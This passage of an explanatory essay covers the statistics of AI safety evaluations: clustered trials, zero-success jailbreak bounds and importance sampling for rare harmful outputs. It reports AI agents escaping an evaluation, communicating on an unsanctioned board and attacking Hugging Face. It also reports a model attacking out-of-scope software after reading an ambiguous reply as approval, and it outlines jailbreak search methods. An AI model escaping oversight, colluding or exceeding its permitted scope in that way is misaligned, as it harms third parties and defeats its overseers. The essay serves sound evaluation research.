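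An analyst also has to choose the clusters, because a trial often belongs to several at once, such as a prompt, a template and a scenario. The interval has to reflect the broadest level over which the claim is supposed to hold. Clustering by prompt is enough for a claim about new prompts in the same scenario, but a claim about new scenarios requires testing many scenarios, even if the data are clustered correctly.

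### 9,000 answers to 90 prompts

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) proposes a method that treats every response as an independent trial. Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST), which borrows from the stress tests engineers use to expose weak electronic parts, sends the same prompts many times, sometimes at higher temperatures, and estimates the failure probability per response. The main test used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each of four models answered every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, giving 9,000 responses per model.

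Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation and warns that responses may be correlated for technical reasons, such as effects of the servers that run the model. The approximation is reasonable for one fixed prompt, and a binomial interval around that prompt's failure rate makes sense. Pooling responses from different prompts is a problem because responses to the same prompt resemble one another far more than responses to different prompts do.

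Results from Broadwater's companion paper, which compares depth with breadth, let us check how much more. In a shallow test with three samples per prompt, 14.4% of responses failed. If the responses were independent, about 63% of the combinations of prompt and model would have had no failures, but 81.7% had none. If the failure rates follow a Beta distribution, that gap implies a ρ of about 0.8. Some of the correlation comes from differences between models, since one of the four failed 31.9% of the time and the others roughly 7% to 11%, but most of it comes from the prompts. At temperature zero, these models are much closer to model A than to model B.

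With ρ = 0.8, the design effect for 100 samples per prompt is about 80, so the 9,000 responses are equivalent to about 112 independent ones. Taking only 20 samples per prompt would have given the equivalent of 111 independent responses. A category with five prompts has 500 responses, which are equivalent to about six independent ones.

Broadwater found that estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and suggests that testers could stop once they do. A stable estimate shows that resampling the same prompts further is pointless, but it doesn't show that the estimate is close to the rate for the whole category. The estimate is an average for these 90 prompts, and another 90 from the same categories could have a different average.

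The paper's main comparison holds up reasonably well. Broadwater estimates that Google's Gemma 3N E4B failed on 19.5% of responses and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 7.8%, though the two had almost the same score in the shallow test. Treating all 9,000 responses as independent gives intervals less than two points wide. With 112 effective trials, the intervals are 13% to 28% for Gemma and 4% to 14% for GPT-OSS, which overlap slightly. Both models answered the same prompts, so testing the difference directly would be more precise than comparing two separate intervals. Gemma probably does fail more often, but the ratio of 2.49 is much too uncertain to report to three digits. The ratio also depends on the definition of failure, which here includes incoherent text and answers that avoid the request without explicitly refusing it. If only harmful responses are counted, the rates are 5.4% and 1.3%.

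The paper uses a bootstrap over prompts, which is the right unit, for its chart of failure rates at different temperatures. But its figures for people who deploy these models are single numbers, such as 19,504 expected failures in 100,000 queries for Gemma.

The expected count in this projection doesn't depend on the responses being independent, although Broadwater states that the projection assumes they are. It depends only on the 100,000 queries resembling the 90 test prompts, all of which came from risk categories. Dependence affects how much the actual count is likely to differ from the expected one. If the failure rate is exactly 19.5% and the responses are independent, the difference will usually be at most about 250. If the queries consist of 1,000 prompts that users send 100 times each, and ρ is again 0.8, the difference will usually be at most about 2,200.

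### 700 of 1,200 agents

Trials depend on one another most when the agents being tested can communicate. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI later confirmed that they had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

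That is 58% of the agents. They worked on the same evaluation and could read one another's messages, so for most purposes this is one observation of one group, and the binomial interval for 700 in 1,200, about 56% to 61%, is too narrow. The maximum effective sample size is the number of clusters divided by ρ. With one cluster and a ρ of 0.5, the 1,200 agents would be equivalent to two independent ones. Estimating ρ requires a comparison between groups, so it can't be done from a single incident.

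Two different situations could have led to the same count. In the first, each agent decides independently and has a 58% chance of joining an attack, so almost every group of 1,200 would produce between 665 and 735 attackers. In the second, no agent starts an attack in 99 groups out of 100, but in the remaining group one does, and 58% of the others follow. An agent picked at random from all the groups would then have about a 0.6% chance of taking part, compared with 58% in the first situation.

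We can't distinguish between these cases from this incident, partly because people investigated this group only because an attack had happened. The 58% is the rate of participation in an attack already under way. Joining was common but not automatic, since about 500 agents stayed out. To estimate how often a group starts an attack, investigators would need to count the groups in which nothing happened. To estimate what one agent would do alone, they would need to test agents that really couldn't communicate.

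### Many runs of one scenario

Isolating the runs prevents one from affecting another, but the runs still have things in common. In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's models would attack software outside the permitted scope, this time in a simulation with no access to live systems. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security.

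Both nonzero percentages would fit a test with 48 runs per model, in which Astra completed 14 attacks and Sol three. The interval for 14 in 48 is 18% to 43%. Repeating the scenario thousands of times would narrow the interval to one or two percentage points, but the extra precision would apply only to that scenario.

Astra's behavior seems to have depended on details of the test. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment. It sometimes took this as approval, so a different reply might have changed the rate. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra completed attacks only occasionally. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. Any such sign built into the scenario would be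 present in every run.

Adding more runs of the same scenario can do little to improve an estimate of the average rate across scenarios. As a rough example, suppose the average rate across all relevant scenarios is 29%, and the rates for individual scenarios have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A tester who estimates the average from one scenario has a standard error of 21 points with 50 runs and 20 points with 5,000. If the tester instead splits 50 runs evenly across ten scenarios, the standard error is 9 points.

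The ranking of the three models is better supported than the 29.2% figure, because all three faced the same conditions. The report can support the claim that Astra attacked more often than its predecessors in this simulation, but a different scenario could change the size of the gap or even reverse it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says in its change log that an absence of observed failures in the company's own alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

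A later AISI test shows that a shared flaw can underlie results that are identical in every run. In December 2026, the institute reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs starts at 76%, so another run of the same test would very probably succeed.

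But a configuration error had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Every run had this error, so comparing the runs can't show how much it helped. The network also had no security team to respond to an attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. AISI plans to test the next version from starting positions both outside and inside the network.

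## No universal jailbreak in 1,500 attacks: what a zero shows

A test can also end with no successes. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, published a leaderboard that ranks models by how well their safeguards resist jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test behind it. The researchers ran the same 1,500 attacks against the flagship models of four companies and counted the universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on most of the harmful requests in a domain. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from a set of 67 known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500 from the same set.

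| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What the test counts as universal

The 6.3% for Grok is a trait frequency, the share of attacks that are universal. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests, so an attack needs at least 54 successes in one domain. An attack that reaches the threshold in several domains still counts once, so Grok's total of 448 counts different attacks.

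An attack that works on 60% of a domain's requests counts as a failure, although it would be very useful to an attacker. The zero for Claude Fable 5 therefore doesn't mean that no attack has ever worked against it. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. It lifted the restrictions on June 30, after a fix, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

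Running every attack on all 360 requests would have been too expensive, so the team screened them first. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than four. The remaining attacks had to succeed on at least half of another 24 requests before the team ran them on the full set. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first screen about 97% of the time, so the screening probably missed few universal jailbreaks.

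The judge may also have missed universal jailbreaks. It counted a response as a success only if all three of its automated graders did. On 600 responses that people had labeled, its false-positive rate was only 2.3%, but it missed 23.6% of the harmful responses. At those error rates, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76% on average, barely above the threshold. One that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and usually fall below it. In biology the judge missed a third of the harmful responses, so even a perfect attack would average only 67%.

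These error rates may not apply exactly to the main test, because the team balanced most of the labeled sample between responses the judge had flagged and responses it had not. The strongest attacks may also draw fuller answers, which are easier to recognize. People also read 200 randomly chosen responses from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review counted none as a jailbreak. The judge is therefore unlikely to have missed large numbers of successes against models of this kind, but because the reviewers found no jailbreaks, nobody has measured how many it misses on them.

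A simpler test separated the models less well. Timm and colleagues also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any jailbreak. Grok complied at least once with 15 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol look equally safe on this test, but the team found 249 universal jailbreaks for one and none for the other.

### The rule of three

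Since the Wald interval fails when there are no successes, a useful limit has to come from asking how large the true rate could be before a zero becomes implausible. If a share p of the attacks that the software can generate are universal, the chance that n random ones all fail is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

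For n = 1,000, the limit is 0.299%. If a higher share of attacks were universal jailbreaks, more than 95% of random samples of 1,000 attacks would include at least one.

The upper limit is approximately 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It works because, for small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p)^n is close to −np, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Zero successes in 1,000 attacks gives a limit of 0.3%, and a tester who wants a limit of one in 10,000 needs 30,000 attacks without a success. This limit is one-sided, but the two-sided Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues use in their chart, extends slightly further, to 0.38% for zero in 1,000.

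Unlike most red-team attacks, the random ones here were drawn from a fixed set, which contains more than 100 million valid combinations. The binomial calculation is therefore justified for attacks from that generator. If the software draws all the combinations about equally often, 0.3% of them is around 300,000 attacks. The result for Claude Fable 5 is compatible with anything from zero to hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks that the same software could produce.

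The limit doesn't apply to attacks built on other ideas. Each of the 1,000 attacks uses one of 23 core strategies, so the results are much less informative about a 24th. If success depended only on the core strategy, the attacks would count as 23 trials, and the upper limit for a new strategy would be 12%.

### Why the two kinds of attack don't add up

Adding the expert-guided attacks gives zero in 1,500, or an upper limit of 0.2% by the rule of three. This limit has no useful meaning because it applies to a mixture of two random attacks to every expert-guided one, which no attacker has a reason to use. The results for Grok show how much a pooled rate depends on the mixture. Its rate was 6.3% for random attacks and 77% for expert-guided ones, and the pooled rate of 30% describes neither. If FAR.AI had run 500 random attacks and 1,000 expert-guided ones, the same two rates would have given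 a pooled rate of 53%.

Taken alone, the 500 expert-guided attacks give an upper limit of 0.6%. This is only a rough guide, because the attacks aren't a random sample. One person chose them, favoring techniques with a good record and leaving out those that seemed weak. The limit might apply to another 500 attacks of the same kind by this red-teamer, but another expert might do better. Nobody tuned these attacks to any model, so the same red-teamer might also do better after studying how a particular model responds.

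The zero from expert-guided attacks still helps limit the plausible success rate of random attacks, provided that expert guidance multiplies the rate by a similar factor across models. It multiplied the rate by about 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini. If it did the same for Claude Fable 5, a limit of 0.6% on expert-guided attacks would imply a limit of 0.02% to 0.05% on random ones, well below the 0.3% from the random attacks alone. Timm and colleagues provide some support for this assumption, because the expert did best in the same domains as the random search. However, that pattern comes from the two weak models. A well-defended model may have filters aimed at the popular techniques an expert would try first, which would make the multiplier smaller.

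### Does finding one cost more than $14,200?

FAR.AI also reports the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak. In the random search, it was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Each average is the total spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which implies that the team spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI reports a cost above $14,200.

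A reader could easily take this to mean that FAR.AI spent $14,200 and found nothing. The claim would then be too strong. Suppose finds arrive at a constant average rate of one per M dollars. The chance of finding nothing after spending S dollars is

e^(−S/M)

If the true average cost were $14,200, a search with that budget would still find nothing e^(−1), or 37%, of the time. The 95% lower limit on the average cost is the value at which the search would have a 5% chance of finding nothing, which is about a third of the search's budget. A failed search that cost $14,200 would therefore support the claim that the average cost is above $4,700.

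Timm and colleagues calculated the $14,200 from a model of an attacker's costs, not from what FAR.AI spent. The search in their model would cost about $42,500. The $14,200 already includes the rule of three, so dividing it by three again would be a mistake.

The limit applies to the average cost, but FAR.AI describes it as if it applied to each attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit's announcement, estimates that an attacker "would likely need to spend more than $14,000" to find a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists. If the average cost is exactly $14,200 and the chance of success is the same for each dollar spent, 63% of attackers will succeed for less than the average, half for less than about $9,800, and one in ten for less than $1,500.

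The dollar figure also depends on whether the attacker screens candidates first. The cost model covers one attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests and runs the full test of 103 only on the promising ones, and another who runs the full test on every candidate. For chemical requests to Grok, screening lowers the estimated cost from $719 to $102. But the limit for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is $14,200 for both attackers. If almost no candidate passes the screen, the cost model's formula gives eight requests per candidate instead of 103, and a limit of roughly $1,100. The $14,200 therefore seems to fit only the attacker who never screens.

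For that attacker, the estimated costs in domains where a jailbreak was found are $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The gap between Gemini and the two strongest models is smallest in the cyber domain, where the limit for the strongest models is only 2.3 times Gemini's estimate. The announcement's claim that costs vary "more than a hundredfold" compares the $14,200 limit with Grok's $58 from the simpler calculation. The true gap could still be far more than a hundredfold, because an attacker might never find a jailbreak for the strongest models. The order of the models is much more certain than the dollar amounts. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their cost model, Grok was always the cheapest to jailbreak and Gemini the second cheapest.

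### How prior beliefs change the answer

None of these limits gives the probability that a model has no universal jailbreak. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is how likely each possibility seemed before the test. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that none of the software's about 100 million combinations is universal against Claude Fable 5. The reader's updated estimate after zero finds in 1,000 random attacks should depend on how common universal jailbreaks would be if any existed.

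| Share of universal attacks, if any exist | Chance of no finds in 1,000 | Probability after the test that none exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 52% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 50% |

The test practically rules out universal jailbreaks that make up 1% of the combinations, but it provides almost no evidence about those that make up one in 100,000. A reader who expects any remaining jailbreaks to be very rare should hardly change their mind.

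The upper limit on the share depends less on the prior. If every share from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the 95% limit is still 0.3%. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to shares near 0% and 100%, lowers the limit to 0.19%.

Most people who ask whether a model is secure care about all possible attacks, and past testing suggests a pessimistic prior. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at AISI, Davies reported that every frontier system the institute had tested was vulnerable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes safeguards as improving but still open to universal jailbreaks. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that a skilled team could find a universal jailbreak for any current model, and thinks that a search like FAR.AI's would find one 30% of the time when this is possible. After a failed search, the reader should still be 93% sure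 that a skilled team could find one.

### What other searches found

Other testers had already found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, a few days before FAR.AI tested the model, describes several rounds of testing by AISI. In every round up to the launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as searching for software vulnerabilities, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before the launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. On August 3, five days after the leaderboard appeared, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave is the chief executive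 of FAR.AI and a co-author of the leaderboard report.

FAR.AI also ran its 1,500 attacks against the previous model, GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreak, but The Decoder reports that AISI had developed a universal cyber jailbreak for that model in six hours.

These results are compatible because the two organizations measured different things. FAR.AI estimated how common universal jailbreaks are among fixed combinations of known techniques. AISI tested whether experts could break the system by adapting to it. AISI's testers could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. A real attacker has none of this information, so an outsider would probably need more hours than AISI did. FAR.AI left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues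 acknowledge that such methods can work particularly well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

The word "universal" is also used for jailbreaks with very different success rates. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. OpenAI calls this a universal jailbreak, but a 10% success rate would be far below FAR.AI's threshold. The later 0% shows that the fix stopped this attack, but it sets no upper limit on the next attack's success rate,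 because OpenAI designed the fix with this one in mind.

After one of Anthropic's own tests found no universal jailbreak, a later test of an updated system found one. Early in 2025, Anthropic reported on a bug bounty for a version of Claude guarded by classifiers, in which testers had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. None of the 183 participants succeeded in an estimated 3,000 hours of work. In February, Anthropic opened an updated version to the public with eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one found a universal jailbreak.

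The first result did not rule out the second. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 3,000 hours gives an upper limit of one find per 1,000 hours, and the second result, one find in 3,700 hours, is well below that. At a constant rate of one find per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour search would find nothing 44% of the time. The comparison is approximate because the system and the questions had changed, and because an hour of searching by a beginner is less effective than an hour by an expert.

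Measuring the time needed to jailbreak a model, rather than counting attacks, can show progress even when every model eventually breaks. Davies reported that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models, a change that a table of which models AISI had broken would not have shown.

### The case for a minimum standard

FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard, and a limited search is well suited to that. A single confirmed universal jailbreak proves that a model is vulnerable, whatever population the attack came from. Passing the test shows only that known techniques, combined in simple ways, rarely or never work, as Timm and colleagues clearly state. They argue that a company whose model fails has little excuse, because other developers already use defenses against these attacks in their products.

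The test also compares the models fairly, since all four faced the same attacks. If Claude Fable 5 had Gemini's true rate of 1.8%, 1,000 random attacks would all fail in fewer than one in ten million tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore more robust than the other two against this kind of attack, but the test can't rank those two against each other. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require such a standard when they buy AI systems, or use the results to decide which models need closer testing.

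A fixed standard can lose its value if developers train their models on its attacks. A zero would then be good evidence that a model resists those attacks, but weak evidence that it resists others. FAR.AI withholds details of the successful attacks from the public and plans to revise the set over time. Because it shares an unredacted report with developers to help them fix the problems, each new edition will need attacks they haven't seen.

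Another approach is to rate each jailbreak instead of estimating how common jailbreaks are. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published a draft framework for this. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Two measure severity, based on how much capability the attacker gains and how wide a range of tasks the jailbreak covers. The other two measure likelihood, based on how easy the jailbreak is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scheme when it made Claude Fable 5 available again. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on its version before then.

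A score of 0 for ease of discovery means that an attacker needs a lot of money, privileged access or specialized infrastructure. A score of 3 means that anyone can look the technique up. AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol would probably score low for ease of discovery, because the testers had inside access, but high for capability gained. The jailbreaks FAR.AI found against Grok would score higher for ease of discovery because, according to the announcement, some of their components take about 15 minutes to find with an ordinary web search. These scores don't require a population of possible attacks, so they are easier to apply to human experts' work than a percentage.

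However, the discovery score can change suddenly. A jailbreak that took experts months to find becomes a 3 once somebody posts it online, and if it is universal, it then works for everyone who reads the post. The framework also doesn't cover failed searches. If a model has no known universal jailbreak, testers can only report how they searched, which attacks they left out and how much effort they made.

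## Measuring a one-in-10,000 failure on a single prompt

Many prompts that never succeed in 1,000 attempts still succeed once in 10,000. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to five open-weight models. They took one answer per request at temperature 0, then 10,000 per request at temperature 1.

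| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be the judge's false positives, which build up over repeated attempts. The table also shows only whether a request ever gets a harmful answer. A developer who expects users to send a prompt a million times needs to know its elicitation probability, because a probability of one in 10,000 would produce about 100 harmful answers, while one in a million would produce about one.

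### What plain sampling costs

The obvious way to measure an elicitation probability p is to send the prompt n times and count. The relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by p, is

√[(1 − p)/(np)] ≈ 1/√(np)

Here np is the expected number of successes, so the precision depends almost entirely on how many successes the tester sees. With p = 1/10,000, a tester expects one success in 10,000 samples, and the relative standard error is 100%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 successes, or a million samples. Doing this for all 313 requests would take 313 million answers per model, and the judge would have to assess each one. For a one-in-a-billion event, the same precision takes about 100 billion samples (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

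### Sampling from a different model

Importance sampling needs far fewer samples because it draws them from a related model that produces the behavior more often. To correct for this, the tester weights each answer by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the sampling model. An answer that the sampling model gives 1,000 times as often as the target model gets a weight of 1/1,000.

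The correction works because of a simple identity. Let t(x) be the probability that the target gives answer x, let q(x) be the probability that the sampling model gives it, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge counts x as harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

p = Σ t(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [t(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

where the sum covers all possible answers. The right-hand side is an average over answers from the sampling model, so a tester can estimate it from n samples:

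estimated p = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ), with w(x) = t(x)/q(x)

The estimate is unbiased as long as the sampling model has some chance of giving every harmful answer that the target can give.

Suppose the target can give two harmful answers to a prompt, with a total probability of one in 10,000.

| Answer | Target | Sampling model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 |
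| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 |
| All harmless answers | 99.99% | 50% | about 2 |

In 500 samples, the tester will see about 200 of A and 50 of B. Their weights add up to 250 × 0.0002 = 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct probability. The relative standard error is about 4.5%. Plain sampling would need five million samples to match that.

This example is ideal because the sampling model makes both harmful answers more common by the same factor. Yang and colleagues split the squared relative standard error into two parts:

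(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The first part depends on r, the share of the sampling model's answers that are harmful. The second depends on D, which measures how differently the two models distribute their harmful answers. If a(x) is answer x's share of the target's harmful answers and b(x) is its share of the sampling model's, then D = Σ a(x)²/b(x) − 1. In the example, A makes up 80% of each model's harmful answers, so D is zero.

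A small D is hard to achieve because real answers are long. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the weight is a product of ratios, one per token. If the sampling model makes each token of a 500-token answer 1% less likely than the target does, the answer's weight is about 150.

### When the sampling model misses a way to fail

The main danger is a kind of harmful answer that the target model sometimes gives but the sampling model almost never does.

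| Answer | Target | Sampling model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.002% | 49.99% | 0.00004 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.008% | 0.01% | 0.8 |
| All harmless answers | 99.99% | 50% | about 2 |

The true probability is still one in 10,000, but 95% of tests with 500 samples never produce answer B. Those tests give an estimate of about 0.2 in 10,000, which is five times too low, with a 95% confidence interval of only 0.18 to 0.22. In nearly all the other tests, B turns up once and the estimate jumps to about 16 in 10,000. The estimate is unbiased, but that only means its average over many tests is correct, and a tester normally runs the test once. D is now about 3,200, and the true relative standard error is about 360%, compared with about 450% for plain sampling with 500 samples. Importance sampling has therefore gained little precision while appearing extremely precise.

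Testers can check the weights in two ways. The first is to calculate an effective sample size from the weights of the harmful answers:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

If 250 harmful answers all have the same weight, the result is 250. If one of them has 100 times the weight of each of the others, the result falls to about 12, which shows that the estimate depends on very few answers. The second check is that the weights of all the answers, including the harmless ones, should average about 1.

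A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. In the second example, a tester who never sees B gets an effective sample size of about 250, because every harmful answer in the sample has the same weight. The average weight also looks right, since B contributes only 0.00008 to it. Yang and colleagues, who use effective sample size to guide the training of their sampling model, likewise note that the observed weights can't show whether the model covers harmful answers nobody has observed.

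### How accurate the estimates were

Angell and colleagues use a version of the target altered to refuse less often as the sampling model. A stronger alteration makes harmful answers more common but the weights more uneven. They therefore tried a range of settings on 10% of the requests, chose the one expected to give the least variable estimates, and used it for every request. For each target model, the chosen setting had a lower error than the others they compared.

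Angell and colleagues then compared estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request with reference values from 10,000 plain samples. Most estimates were close to the reference, and they conclude that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They also tested 20 harmless prompts that might lead a model to flatter the user and 20 that might lead it to invent facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behavior.

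The paper's best-known claim is that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The reference values are too imprecise to confirm this. One success in 10,000 samples has a 95% Wilson interval from about 0.2 to 5.7 in 10,000, so an estimate could match the reference and still be wrong by a factor of five. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their reference is less reliable for very rare answers. They also left out every request with no harmful answer among the 10,000 reference samples, which was 82% of requests for Olmo 3 7B. This biases the reference upward. If a request's true probability is one in 10,000, the reference will be zero 37% of the time, and the remaining values will average 1.6 in 10,000.

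A rival team, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), got much worse results from the same method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They ran it on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 samples, five times for each of three kinds of harmful request. The average estimates were 31% and 44% too low for two kinds and 129% too high for the third. Plain sampling with the same budget would usually have come within about 10% for the first two and 30% for the third. But for the first two kinds, their sampling model gave harmful answers less often than the target did, when it should give them more often. The results therefore probably reflect poor tuning and are weak evidence against a well-tuned version.

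Another of their tests is more worrying because the estimates varied widely even though the sampling model worked as intended. The event was a toxic continuation of a children's story by a very small model, with a reference probability of 1.2 in 100,000. The sampling model produced the event in 45% of its samples, and the effective sample size was 747. But the estimates from separate runs had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, about three times the probability itself. Plain sampling with the same number of samples, 14,336, would have had a smaller standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000.

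On another story, Liu and colleagues also found that broadening the definition of harm after the test made the method's estimates too low. With the original definition, the average estimate was within 3% of the reference. They then lowered the toxicity score that counts as a failure in steps, reusing the same samples. The estimate was 20% too low after the first step and 58% too low after the last, because the sampling model had concentrated on the most toxic answers and seldom gave the milder ones that now counted too.

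Their own method, weighted ensemble sampling, avoids this problem by drawing only from the target. It pauses the model at intervals, makes extra copies of the unfinished answers that look most likely to become harmful, and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weights to keep the total probability the same. After the change of definition, three of the four versions they report stayed within 3% of the reference. The savings are modest, though, since the best version they highlight still needed about half as many samples as plain sampling in the test with 14,336 samples.

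### Events with known probabilities

To test an estimator on very rare events, researchers need events whose true probabilities they can find without waiting for the events to happen. Yang and colleagues used the appearance of particular words in a model's answers. For each ordinary answer, they added up the model's probabilities, at each step, that the word would come next, stopping if it appeared. Even answers without the word contributed to the estimate, so the method gave reliable reference values for probabilities as low as one in a billion.

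They train a separate sampling model for each event, and this training takes up much of the computing. In one test, the event was three given words appearing in order within ten tokens, which had a probability of 1.03 in 10,000. To estimate it within a factor of ten in 95% of tests, their method needed 256 samples and plain sampling needed about 29,000. But with training included, plain sampling took less than half as much computing as their method. For single words rarer than one in ten million, their method used more than 800 times less computing on average. At one in 10,000, importance sampling therefore saves computing mainly when testers can reuse one sampling model for many prompts, as Angell and colleagues do.

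### Rewording the request

An estimate for one prompt applies only to its exact wording. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok 3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without asking it to make them more effective. Grok refused to reword the other four, which concerned biological threats. The rewordings meant much the same as the originals but often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19% for Phi-4, and from 2 in 10,000 to 45% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

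Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates favors overestimates, so Angell and colleagues checked the result with plain sampling on 100 requests. With 100 answers sampled per prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the shares were 5% and 31%.

The lowest estimates are less trustworthy. Phi-4's estimated probability of failing on another request was 5 in a trillion. Nobody could check that by plain sampling, and a tester would get a similarly tiny number if the sampling model had missed the target's most common failing answers.

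Estimating a prompt's failure probability with a relative standard error of 10% doesn't help a developer much if an ordinary change of wording can raise that probability a thousandfold. Rough estimates for several wordings are usually more informative than a precise estimate for one.

### Extrapolating from a model that often fails

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a version of the target that refuses less often, but they don't weight its answers. They blend the two models in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. If α is the original's share of the blend, they assume that

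log₁₀(compliance rate) ≈ a + bα

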